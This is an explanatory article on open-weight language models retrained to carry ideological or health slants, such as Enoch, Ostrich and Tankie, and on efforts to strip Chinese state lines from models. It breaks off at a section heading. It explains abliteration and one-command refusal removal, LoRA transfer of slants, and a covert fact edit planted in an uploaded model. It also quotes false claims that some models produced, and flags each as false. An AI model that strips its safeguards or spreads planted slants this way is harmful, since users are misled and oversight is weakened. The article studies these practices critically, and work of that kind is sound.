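# Ideologically retuned open-weight models and how to detect them

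## What is an ideologically retuned open-weight model?

The Consumer Wellness Center, a non-profit, took a language model that the French company Mistral had released for anyone to download and trained it further on what the center describes as over 100 million pages about nutrition, natural health and related subjects. It then published the retrained model, saying it aimed to overcome "the pro-pharma bias found in nearly all base models".

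A language model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training, and then run or change the model. It is ideologically retuned if someone has changed those weights so that its output favours a worldview or a set of disputed claims. The term doesn't imply that the change was good or bad. For example, CWC describes its training as removing a slant, but a critic would say it added one.

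Many models are available to retune. More than half of the foundation models offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight, according to OECD figures in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can modify these models however they like, and that the developer cannot recall existing copies.

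### From weights to words

A language model is a neural network: layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength. Those strengths are the weights, and the CWC model has 12 billion of them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position in the text, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities p:

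pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Since every probability shares the same denominator, the ratio between any two depends only on the gap between their logits: ln(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂. If a prompt ends by asking for "true" or "false", the gap between those two logits measures how much more likely the model is to give one answer than the other, in units called log-odds.

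Developers set the weights in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Developers then do chat training, the main part of what the literature calls post-training, in which they train the model on example answers and reward the outputs that human raters prefer.

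The phrase "base model" has two meanings. Many researchers use it for a model that has only been pretrained. Model pages and other papers use it for whatever model a later fine-tune began from, whether or not that model was chat-trained. "Pretrained-only model" is the clearer name for the first, and "starting model" for the second.

Fine-tuning continues the same weight adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can change every weight, but a method called LoRA needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to an existing weight matrix: W′ = W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. This reduction in computing puts retuning within reach of individuals. In 2024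 a team at Brown University used methods that make small adjustments to push Llama and Mistral models to the political left or right. Its leader, Sherief Reda, put the work at "about a day on a laptop computer", according to Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned*.

### Hubs, cards and copies

People publish the results on model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the best known. A publisher can describe a model there on a page called a model card. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers to cover the training data, intended uses, limitations and test results, and lets them declare which model theirs derives from. They can list theirs as a fine-tune, an adapter (LoRA matrices published without the model they modify), a quantised version or a merge. All of this is optional, and according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, a publisher may upload a model with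 no card.

A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds the weights but lets the model fit on an ordinary computer. A 12-billion-weight model takes up about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 6 at 4 bits. The CWC file is a 4-bit copy. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and may carry over a slant that only one of them had. A downloaded model may be several such steps removed from the training that produced its slant.

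### Four things a retuning can change

Retuning could change how a model answers questions about vaccines in several ways. It could change what the model refuses, so that it explains how a parent can get an exemption from a school vaccine requirement when it previously declined to. It could change the opinions the model voices, such as whether schools should have that requirement. It could also change how the model frames the subject. Asked for a short history of vaccination, one version might open with smallpox and the other with a contaminated batch, though every sentence in both may be accurate. Finally, it could change what the model treats as fact, such as whether the measles vaccine causes autism.

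A model's refusals and the slant of its answers can change separately. When DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in early 2025, journalists noticed mainly that it refused politically sensitive questions. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes a less conspicuous general tendency in Alibaba's Qwen3 models to give positive information on anything to do with China. Removing refusals would leave that tendency in place. Some makers of retuned models make the same distinction. The model card for LazarusAI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*, a fine-tune of a later Qwen model, lists ideological censorship, refusal behaviour and "state-narrative framing" as separate targets.

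The separation matters most for abliteration, the usual recipe behind "uncensored" models. Its practitioners run the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, and record the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. They then scale r to length one and remove the part of the weight matrices that writes along it, replacing W with W′ = W − rrᵀW. The procedure supplies no new claims or arguments. *Refusal Steering* (2025) presents a related method for political topics in Chinese models as lifting a constraint on what the model already encodes, without changing its knowledge or deliberately adding bias.

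So abliteration alone counts as a change to refusals, not as ideological retuning. This excludes many models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. Those figures include models uncensored by fine-tuning, but in either case the defining aim was to remove safeguards, and the totals are a poor guide to how many models anyone has trained towards a worldview.

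Abliteration also changes behavior unrelated to refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two models and their abliterated versions make 21,600 predictions of whether Warsaw shares would rise or fall. The unmodified models never refused the task, yet the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. These results cover only two model families and one financial task, and they give no reason to expect a drift towards any particular ideology. Abliteration is still likely to mislead testers, because once a model stops declining political questions, its answers reveal existing political leanings that earlier tests could not record.

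### Factual priors

The change in factual claims is the easiest to put a number on. A model's factual prior for a claim is the probability it gives to that claim when the prompt supplies no evidence about it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the claim is "this herbal tea cures type 1 diabetes", which is false. The starting model gives it 0.03 and the retuned model 0.60. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so:

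- starting model: ln(0.03/0.97) = ln(0.0309) ≈ −3.48
- retuned model: ln(0.60/0.40) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41
- change: 0.41 − (−3.48) ≈ 3.9

The odds have gone from about 32 to 1 against the claim to 3 to 2 in its favour, a roughly 48-fold increase. Log-odds are better than percentage points here because they show changes near zero. A rise in probability from 0.0003 to 0.03 is only about three percentage points, but it multiplies the odds about a hundredfold and adds 4.6 to the log-odds.

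The prior also matters once evidence arrives. If a testimonial is ten times more likely to exist if the tea works than if it doesn't, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the tea works by ten. That raises the starting model's probability from 0.03 to 0.24 and the retuned model's from 0.60 to 0.94. Real models may not follow the rule, but the same document can still leave one model doubtful and the other nearly certain.

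Measuring a model's preferences takes some care. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared logits for the answers "A" and "B" in questions about disputes between countries. They asked each question in two opposite forms to detect models that just prefer a letter, and they checked how much total probability the two letters received. For one pretrained-only Mistral model the total was 0.0004, and a ratio between probabilities this small is weak evidence of a preference.

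A tester can measure a change in a model's answers without showing that the new answers are wrong. The evidence has settled the questions about the tea and about the measles vaccine and autism, so a tester can score those answers as true or false. Whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children depends partly on how one weighs liberty against protection, which no trial will decide. A tester can report how far the model moved on that question but cannot mark it wrong. Some factual questions are also still open, for example when a supplement has had only a few small trials with conflicting results. On these, a tester can fairly criticize a model for sounding surer than the evidence allows, in either direction. A phrase like "pro-pharma bias" can cover distrust of companies, a view on what medicine should value, and claims about which substances treat which diseases, and only the last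 of these can be checked against evidence, and only in part.

### Ordinary models lean too

CWC's premise that starting models already have a slant has general support, at least in politics. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a 62-item political questionnaire in 14 languages and hundreds of variations. Most came out left on economics and libertarian on social questions, and this lean was stronger in larger models. In the smallest Gemma, half of the economic answers leaned left, as chance would produce, compared with 71 per cent in the largest. The smallest model therefore scored near the centre because its answers had no consistent direction, not because they were moderate. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, had also found that the lean grew with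 size in seven open-weight chat models, with exceptions in languages such as Turkish and Persian.

Other methods give broadly similar results. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026), models voted on thousands of real Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions. Most voted centre-left, though the models tested were mostly small and are now old. In the role-play tests of *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but its score was too close to zero to distinguish from it.

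How far a model leans politically depends heavily on who is asking and on the task. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 partisan survey questions to six models. By default, the models stood closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the asker identified as a conservative Republican, the figure dropped to between 14 and 43 per cent. The task can even reverse the direction of the lean. Gemma 3 27B's questionnaire answers leaned left about seven times in ten, but in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which gave models equal shares of left, centre and right news articles to summarise, 66 per cent of its summaries leaned right.

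Researchers disagree about where the leanings come from. Bladon and Bent compared seven pretrained-only models with their chat-trained versions and traced geopolitical bias to chat training. The clearest case was Qwen 2.5, which scored −0.15 log-odds on favouring China before chat training, indistinguishable from neutral, and +2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1. They acknowledge that the pretrained-only models may hold preferences that their questions failed to draw out. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports that doubt by tracing biases in reward models, which grade answers during chat training, back to the pretrained models they are built on. According to the literature summary in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), pretrained-only models are often near neutral and chat-trained ones further left, but political orientations are already present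 in the pretraining data. The evidence so far suggests that chat training makes many leanings visible and strengthens some, but that models already have some leanings before it begins.

Calling a model "altered" is meaningless without naming the reference it is compared with. Zero on a scale is not a suitable reference. Debevc and colleagues note that the centre of their questionnaire, which dates from 2001, need not match the average opinion of any living public. "The original model" is also too vague, because it could mean the pretrained-only version or the chat-trained one. For example, a fine-tune of Qwen 2.5 that scored exactly 0 on Bladon and Bent's China scale would have moved almost three log-odds units away from China relative to the chat-trained Qwen, but hardly at all relative to the pretrained-only Qwen.

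## Which such models have been published, and by whom?

The retuned models that are easiest to find come from individuals and small organisations, most of whom announce the slant themselves. This is partly a selection effect, since a model is easier to find if its maker advertises its slant. Most of these makers care about health or politics. Their resources range from a single graphics card to a budget of about $2 million.

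### Health and natural living

Enoch is the Consumer Wellness Center's retrained Mistral model. Mike Adams, who founded the alternative-health site Natural News and the video platform Brighteon, led its development. On the model card, the center lists science papers, transcripts, books and articles as training data and says it used no chat logs or user comments. It also claims that Enoch outperforms "far larger and more complex models", but gives no test results.

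Adams described a broader aim when he launched Enoch as a free online service in July 2025. He told followers of Brighteon's Telegram channel that it would let alternative journalists research "every major censored topic imaginable", including vaccines, the 2020 election and free energy. He said it had cost under $2 million over about 20 months. In November, Brighteon announced that the company Above Phone was shipping phones and laptops with Enoch preinstalled. The model runs at five or six tokens a second on these devices and needs no internet connection, which Adams argues prevents anyone from censoring it or monitoring its users.

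Adams published several of Enoch's answers at the launch. One prompt asked it to explain "why climate change is a junk science hoax". The answer gave nine reasons, among them that temperatures had not risen for two decades, which is false, and that the real goal was to reduce the world's population. But the prompt already called climate change a hoax, and chat models often go along with the premise of a question. Adams did not show how the original Mistral model answers the same prompt, so we can't tell from this example how much of the answer came from the retraining.

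Some of Enoch's errors don't support its argument. Another prompt was about how the "deep state" had tried to destroy Roger Stone, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump. Enoch's answer included the false claim that the sentencing judge cut Stone's 40-month prison term to 40 days of home confinement. Trump commuted the sentence. A lenient judge weakens the story of persecution, so this looks like a fabrication any small model could produce. Anyone counting Enoch's false statements would have to separate such mistakes from those that reflect its slant.

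David Gorski, a surgeon and longtime critic of alternative medicine, attacked the project before any model existed, in Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023). He granted that Adams "has a point" about the dominance of technology and drug companies, but argued that Adams's purpose was to sell products and that a model trained on his material would repeat its errors. Adams does have a commercial interest, as the Telegram channel that promotes Enoch also advertises supplements from his Health Ranger Store. Greece Fact Check counts Natural News and its affiliated sites among the "most prolific disinformation networks" of the Covid-19 pandemic. Gorski also wondered whether Adams would just relabel his old search software as AI, but the project produced a working language model.

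The Ostrich series covers some of the same topics. Its developer, etemiz, trains models on health, fasting, faith, gardening, Bitcoin and Nostr, a decentralised social network. In the model card *Ostrich 27B*, etemiz writes that "wisdom that liberates is missing or underrepresented in AI space", either because someone left it out on purpose or because other material outnumbers it. The developer recommends the model to homeschoolers and to people who want a private second opinion on their health, but acknowledges that no current model is completely truthful.

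An early version, *Ostrich-70B*, started from Meta's Llama 3 70B and appeared under a different account name, some1nostr. In the model card, some1nostr described the training data as "mostly what makes sense to me", including some videos that YouTube had banned, and warned that the answers would often be unreliable. This is more candid than most model cards about how the data was chosen, but it isn't enough to reconstruct the choice.

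Recent versions show how cheaply a maker can carry a slant forward. The July 2026 model is a plain average of the weights of two earlier Ostriches, one made from Qwen3.5 and the other from Qwen3.6. A version for Qwen3.8 followed on 15 August. Featherless' *etemiz/Ostrich-27B-Qwen3.8-260815* (2026), a hosting company's summary of that version, describes it as a blend of "LoRA extractions" from the older fine-tunes. To extract a LoRA, a developer subtracts the starting model's weights from the fine-tune's and approximates the difference with a LoRA product:

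W(fine-tune) − W(start) ≈ BA

Adding BA to a newer model's weights can transfer part of the change without retraining, as long as the layers have the same dimensions.

On the July model card, etemiz quotes an Ostrich model's passage about the moon landing. The passage describes other models' accounts as "a sanitized version of events" that leaves out classified documents the authorities still withhold. It does not claim the landing was faked. Apart from the unsupported remark about documents, the slant is in the framing, which a true-or-false test would miss.

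Sally has a much narrower slant. A1C Insights, which sells a health app bundled with a glucose monitor, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on its own protocol for metabolic health. According to the company's *Sally Metabolic-Health LLM Leaderboard*, the protocol teaches that insulin drives fat storage and that "calories alone don't tell the story". Nutrition researchers still argue about this carbohydrate-insulin model, so a tester could fault Sally only for stating it too confidently. The company also trained Sally to refuse requests such as fasting plans for children, pregnant women or people with type 1 diabetes.

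Sally averages 55.2 on four standard medical tests, slightly above Llama 3.1 8B (53.3) and far below Claude Opus 4.7 (79.2). The company prefers its own test of 85 pairs of answers, each with one answer that follows the protocol and one that goes against it. Sally picked the answer that follows the protocol in 83 pairs, or 97.6 per cent. The company asserts that any other model would score about 50 per cent, since none has seen the protocol, but that doesn't follow. A model that has learned conventional dietary advice would consistently reject some of the protocol's answers, scoring well below half on those, and might agree with others, such as eating vegetables before starch. The most useful comparison would be with the unmodified Qwen3-14B.

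### Politics and economics

In February 2026, the developer group WokeAI released three models named Tankie, a usually hostile slang word for communists who defend authoritarian communist states. WokeAI's *Tankie-NB-3B-SFT-v1* describes the middle model as "designed to follow the ideals of Marxism-Leninism". According to AI-RADAR, the group wants to expose "ruling-class myths", give "revolutionary cadre" another tool and debunk the idea that AI can be neutral.

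The makers show answers that the model gave when its system prompt said only that it was an AI assistant. When a user described immigration raids under Trump as fascist and asked what to do, the model called for clandestine cells and the seizure of factories, courts and jails. That user's wording was already partisan, so a neutral question is a better test. Asked who it was, the model replied that it was "a socialist-oriented AI assistant". Nothing in that question or the system prompt suggested socialism, so the answer must come from the weights.

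This took little data. WokeAI's settings specify 120 training steps of 16 sequences each, with at most 2,048 tokens per sequence, over four passes through the data. The dataset therefore holds at most 120 × 16 × 2,048 / 4 ≈ 983,000 tokens, or about eight ordinary books. If that figure and the page count declared for Enoch are both right, the amount of training text does not reliably predict how strongly a model expresses a view.

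There are other communist models besides Tankie. Firestone (2025) published *comrade-ai-2 LoRA (Mistral-7B-Instruct)*, an adapter that makes the model answer from an "anti-revisionist" Marxist-Leninist position. percyraskova's *MLMLML* is a DeepSeek-derived model trained on questions and answers from the communist encyclopedia ProleWiki.

The company Spirit of Satoshi released Satoshi 7B in April 2024. Bitcoin News (2024) names Aleksandar Svetski as the company's founder. The company trained the model on questions and answers about Bitcoin, Austrian economics (a free-market school that distrusts central banks) and what it calls "basedness", meaning political views that are not "woke". In its announcement, reproduced in EZ's *Satoshi 7B*, the company recommends the model to anyone tired of mainstream ones that "avoid answering controversial topics" or wrap their answers in apologies. In one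 of the company's examples, a user asks whether taxation is theft and the model answers yes, without mentioning any other view.

The description of a compressed copy, *Satoshi 7B*, repeats the makers' warning that answers will have a "bitcoin maximalist, Austro-libertarian" bias. *A Bitcoin-native LLM* (2026) criticizes the model for teaching Bitcoin culture rather than technical reasoning, such as working out what a transaction script does. The paper also describes Satoshi 7B as a fine-tune of Zephyr, whereas the makers name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Anyone measuring what the training changed would first need to establish which base model was used.

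Spirit of Satoshi tested its model much as A1C Insights tested Sally. It wrote 250 questions with expected answers and had GPT-4 judge whether each model's reply matched. Satoshi 7B scored highest on "basedness". A high score on such a test shows that the training worked, but not that the expected answers are correct.

### Conspiracy writing and 4chan

In August 2024, a group called disinfo.zone made *Noumenon*, a model intended more for style than persuasion. It was designed to write about continental philosophy, conspiracy, politics and the esoteric in what disinfo.zone calls "exquisite human like prose". The group trained it on one consumer graphics card, using just 14 megabytes of text that it keeps confidential for copyright reasons. It warns that the model "loves to hallucinate books, quotes, etc" and treats this as part of the appeal. An earlier model in the series, *Kenosis*, had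 the same purpose and only 7 billion weights.

Noumenon's makers publish none of its answers to disputed questions, and anyone testing it on them would have to separate three influences. The first is the standing instruction disinfo.zone suggests, which casts the model as a "conspiracist" and "schizo-poster" and would push almost any model towards conspiracy talk. The second is the starting model, an already abliterated version of Mistral NeMo. The third is the 14 megabytes, whose effect is the difference between Noumenon's answers and those of the abliterated model under the same instruction.

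People have trained models on extreme forum posts since at least 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made GPT-4chan. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, which is notorious for racist and extremist content. He then let bots running the model post on the board without telling its users. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning this, and Hugging Face disabled downloads of the model.

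Others have since done the same with newer models. frzr-labs made *Yotsuba* by continuing the pretraining of a Qwen 2.5 model on more than two million threads from the same board. The developers say the outputs do not reflect their own views and are for research and experimentation.

In February 2026 an account called davidafrica published a set of fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with "fourchan" in their names. The summary in Featherless' *davidafrica/qwen2.5-fourchan_s1098_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026) includes a warning that the maker trained this model "bad on purpose". The name appears to list the training settings, including a learning rate of 0.00001, LoRA matrices with an inner dimension of 32, and one pass through the data. The name of another model, *davidafrica/qwen2.5-fourchan_s67_lr1em05_r32_a64_e1* (2026), differs only in the number after the "s", which probably stands for the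 random seed. Training with several seeds lets a researcher separate the effect of the data from chance, which an advocate would have little reason to do. According to Featherless, the same account also published a matching model trained on incel slang.

### How many people use them?

The table gives the makers' own figures. Downloads are for one month, and the months differ. A dash marks a missing figure.

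| Model | Maker | Starting model | Weights (billions) | Released | Declared training data | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Consumer Wellness Center | Mistral NeMo | 12 | July 2025 | Over 100 million pages | 734 |
| Ostrich | etemiz | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | July 2026 | Subjects only | 46 |
| Sally-v1 | A1C Insights | Qwen3-14B | 14 | – | Company protocol | – |
| Tankie 3B | WokeAI | Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking | 3 | February 2026 | One named dataset | 8 |
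| Satoshi 7B | Spirit of Satoshi | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7 | April 2024 | Questions and answers | – |
| Noumenon | disinfo.zone | Abliterated Mistral NeMo | 12 | August 2024 | 14 MB, confidential | 28 |
| "Fourchan" set | davidafrica | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.6 | February 2026 | – | – |

These download counts are small, but they measure use poorly. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, explains that Hugging Face counts downloads per repository and not per person, so one user who starts a fresh cloud machine every day adds to the total every day. The counts also exclude use through a company that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers. Featherless lists Ostrich, Tankie and the fourchan models for that kind of use. Enoch's total also leaves out the online service, direct downloads from Adams's site, the preinstalled phones and etemiz's repost, *Mistral-Nemo-12B-CWC-Enoch-251014-GGUF*,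 which had 116 downloads in a month. In the repost, etemiz praises the model as a step "towards alignment with humanity".

### Advocacy, research, satire and covert influence

Adams, etemiz and Spirit of Satoshi appear to be sincere advocates, since they argue for the same views outside their models. The fourchan set looks like research. The purposes of other makers, such as WokeAI, are harder to judge because the main evidence is what they chose to write. WokeAI addressed its February release to revolutionaries, but Featherless' *WokeAI/Tankie-DPE-12b-SFT* describes the first 12-billion-weight Tankie as a research tool for studying how to instil political bias. "Woke" and "tankie" are also words that opponents normally use, so the project may be partly ironic.

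Bureau of Imaginary Solutions' *CLINAMEN 45B A9B* is pure satire. Its elaborate model card describes a model that "swerves" away from consensus reality and states that no weights exist. A survey that counted model cards without opening the files would wrongly include it.

None of the models described here is a documented case of a maker hiding a slant to sway users. GPT-4chan comes closest, but Kilcher concealed the bots, not the nature of the model. The best-known hidden alteration was a demonstration by the French company Mithril Security, which in 2023 edited a fact in GPT-J, uploaded the result under a name resembling the original developer's, and then announced what it had done.

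The lack of a hostile case in this group is only weak evidence that none exists, because people find slanted models mainly through their names and model cards, and a maker who wanted to hide a slant would write an ordinary card. Even makers with nothing to hide may provide very little information. mii-llm's *propaganda-dpo-sx-v0.1*, an Italian model with 8 billion weights, has an empty card. The only clues to its slant are the word "propaganda" in the names of the model and its dataset, and "sx", a common Italian abbreviation for "left".

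### Why no census exists

Counts of uncensored models depend heavily on the definition. Sokhansanj's 2025 study drew on 8,608 repositories. 10a Labs counted 12,360 from January 2024 to early March 2026, including compressed copies, merges and 178 datasets. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models had tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. This latest count is the lowest even though 10a Labs found production rising steeply into 2026, probably because the three counts cover different things.

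All of these counts depend on makers describing their models in recognisable words. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and cards for terms such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay", none of them political or medical. That search would miss Enoch, whose card contains none of the terms. It would find Noumenon, whose card includes the word "abliterated", but would count it only as another uncensored model. 10a Labs used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and then had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as false matches, and 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement.

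Slanted models would be harder still to find by searching, because each maker uses the terms of their own cause, whereas makers who remove refusals share a vocabulary. Searching for "vaccine" would return ordinary medical models, and searching for "Marxism" would return tools that classify political texts. Settling a doubtful case would require comparing the model's answers with those of its starting model, and the hub holds more than two million models. Slanted models and their training data can also be reused in models with other names. ewald1976 merged a Tankie model with one made for role-play to create *Red Rosie 12B*, and the maker of Featherless' *tank qwen3.5 4b v0.3* trained a new model on WokeAI's data.

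Searching a graph of linked models may work better than searching by keyword. Lin and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), built such a graph and trained a neural network on it to find models similar to a small set of known examples. According to 10a Labs, this found 11,000 uncensored models. Someone could look for slanted models the same way, linking models by shared datasets and declared parent models, but this would work poorly when makers declare neither.

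Slanted models are probably far rarer than uncensored ones, if only because they take more effort to make. Since late 2025, a tool called Heretic has let people remove a model's refusals with a single command, and 10a Labs found that the number of original uncensored models produced each month rose from about 89 to about 338 after its release. Someone who wants a model to promote a worldview still has to collect or generate texts that argue for it, though language models make this easier than it was in 2023, when Gorski predicted a "bandwagon" of ideological AIs. Vice's *AI chatbots are being programmed to spread conspiracy theories* relays a report by the Australian outlet Crikey that conspiracy theorists are now building their own chatbots. But a hidden instruction alone can give a chatbot its slant, so such reports don't show how many people have retuned a model's weights.

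### What the hub allows

Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy leaves a lot of room for interpretation because it depends on what a model is designed for. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, argues that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replies that a determined criminal could remove refusals at home, but that distributing such models to everyone is a different matter.

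The hub enforces the policy unevenly. In early October 2026 it took down a model whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up other models by the same developer, as well as other people's models advertised for the same use, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Image tools show a similar pattern. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's finding that seven of the nine top tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt.

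Stokel-Walker lists no prohibitions on worldviews or disputed health claims, and Enoch, Ostrich and Tankie have all been openly available on the hub. The block on GPT-4chan shows that the company can act against a model because of what it was trained to write, but that case involved hate speech and bots posting among unsuspecting people. To prohibit slant, the company would have to decide what counts as neutral. A ban on false medical claims would be easier to define, but someone would have to test the models.

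Removal would also leave some copies available. 10a Labs found that after the account Triangle104 and its 936 compressed models disappeared from the hub, copies derived from those models remained in circulation. If Hugging Face deleted Enoch's page, etemiz's repost would remain unless the company found that too, and the phones would still work offline.

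## What happens when a model is retuned to remove a government's line?

Chinese open-weight models often repeat their government's account of events, and several groups have retrained them to stop. A model can learn that account from its pretraining text or from later training that adapts it to China's rules, and what the retraining has to undo depends on the source.

### State media in the training data

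In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the first route in six linked studies. They compiled about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. Newspapers had published most of them on orders from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text used to train language models, for long passages that matched these articles.

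Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They made up 1.64 per cent of all documents, but 3 to 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

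OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author of the study, later found that newer models complete such phrases at substantially higher rates.

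To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had originally been trained on little Chinese. They trained separate versions on scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and random Chinese web text, then gave each the same English chat training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably to the government than the original did almost 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

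Commercial models show a similar difference between languages. Nine research assistants compared answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, but only about half the time for questions that had nothing to do with China. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language where the press was less free. That result is a correlation, and may instead reflect people writing more favourably about their own country. The Llama experiment is the best evidence of a causal effect, but it used a small model, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the way they train their models.

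Joshua Tucker, another co-author, said in an interview with Yevgenia Albats (2026), *ИИ* ("AI"), that the focus on controls companies add after pretraining had made the influence of the data itself harder to see. He also said the team had no evidence that China had intended the effect.

### Training to suit the rules

Chinese law requires those later controls. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, developers must fine-tune a model to fit "core socialist values" before they can register it with the internet regulator. Public chatbots probably also have a separate keyword filter, but someone who downloads the weights gets only the effects of the training. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Chinese benchmarks include questions that follow the party's red lines, which gives developers another reason to train for the approved answers.

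The AI company CTGT measured censorship in DeepSeek V4 Flash by matching each sensitive question about China with a similar question about another country (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*). Asked what caused the famine of the Great Leap Forward, the model cited bad weather and mismanagement and declined to give a death toll. Asked about the Soviet famine known as the Holodomor, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. Across 76 political pairs, four AI judges scored the China answers an average of 45 points more censored on a 100-point scale. The team ran the weights on its own machines, so no hosting company's filter could have caused the gap.

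Matched questions show whether a model avoids grim subjects in general or protects a particular government, which a simple count of bad answers can't do. For example, The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false pro-Chinese claims 60 per cent of the time. That figure combines answers that repeat a false claim with answers that fail to correct one, and it is based on ten claims.

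### Why companies want a corrected model

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported that companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, and gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairmen called this use a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

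Other companies feel unable to use Chinese models at all. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues that people underestimate how many such companies there are (cited in Willison, 2025). He attributes the problem to undisclosed training data. Without seeing that data, a buyer can't rule out that a model will insert hidden flaws into code or bring in Chinese values indirectly. Removing the state line from a model's political answers could reassure such a buyer about values, but would provide little evidence about whether its code has hidden flaws.

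### The first corrections

In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retuned version of a DeepSeek model that had come out weeks earlier. The name refers to the year of American independence. Perplexity said that human experts had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. It said it then collected about 40,000 user prompts on those topics, in several languages, and trained the model to answer them.

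Other companies did less. China Media Project called the corporate efforts to clean up DeepSeek "inconsistent and often surface", and suggested that Nvidia might be approving official propaganda by failing to filter it out. Nvidia declined to comment.

Perplexity's correction may have been fragile. Can Rager, David Bau and colleagues probed a smaller version of R1 1776 for topics it would refuse. The correction held in the full-precision model, but a quantised copy again produced refusals that matched the party's line. Quantisation rounds a model's weights, which can cancel the small changes that fine-tuning often makes, and this may be why the old behaviour returned. Many people run quantised copies, so a maker who tests only the full-precision model may be testing a version that few users run.

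ReAligned-Qwen3.5, a more recent attempt by LazarusAI and Eric Hartford, targets framing as well as refusals. Hartford was already known for the Dolphin series of uncensored models.

### How Nous Research made Arete-27B

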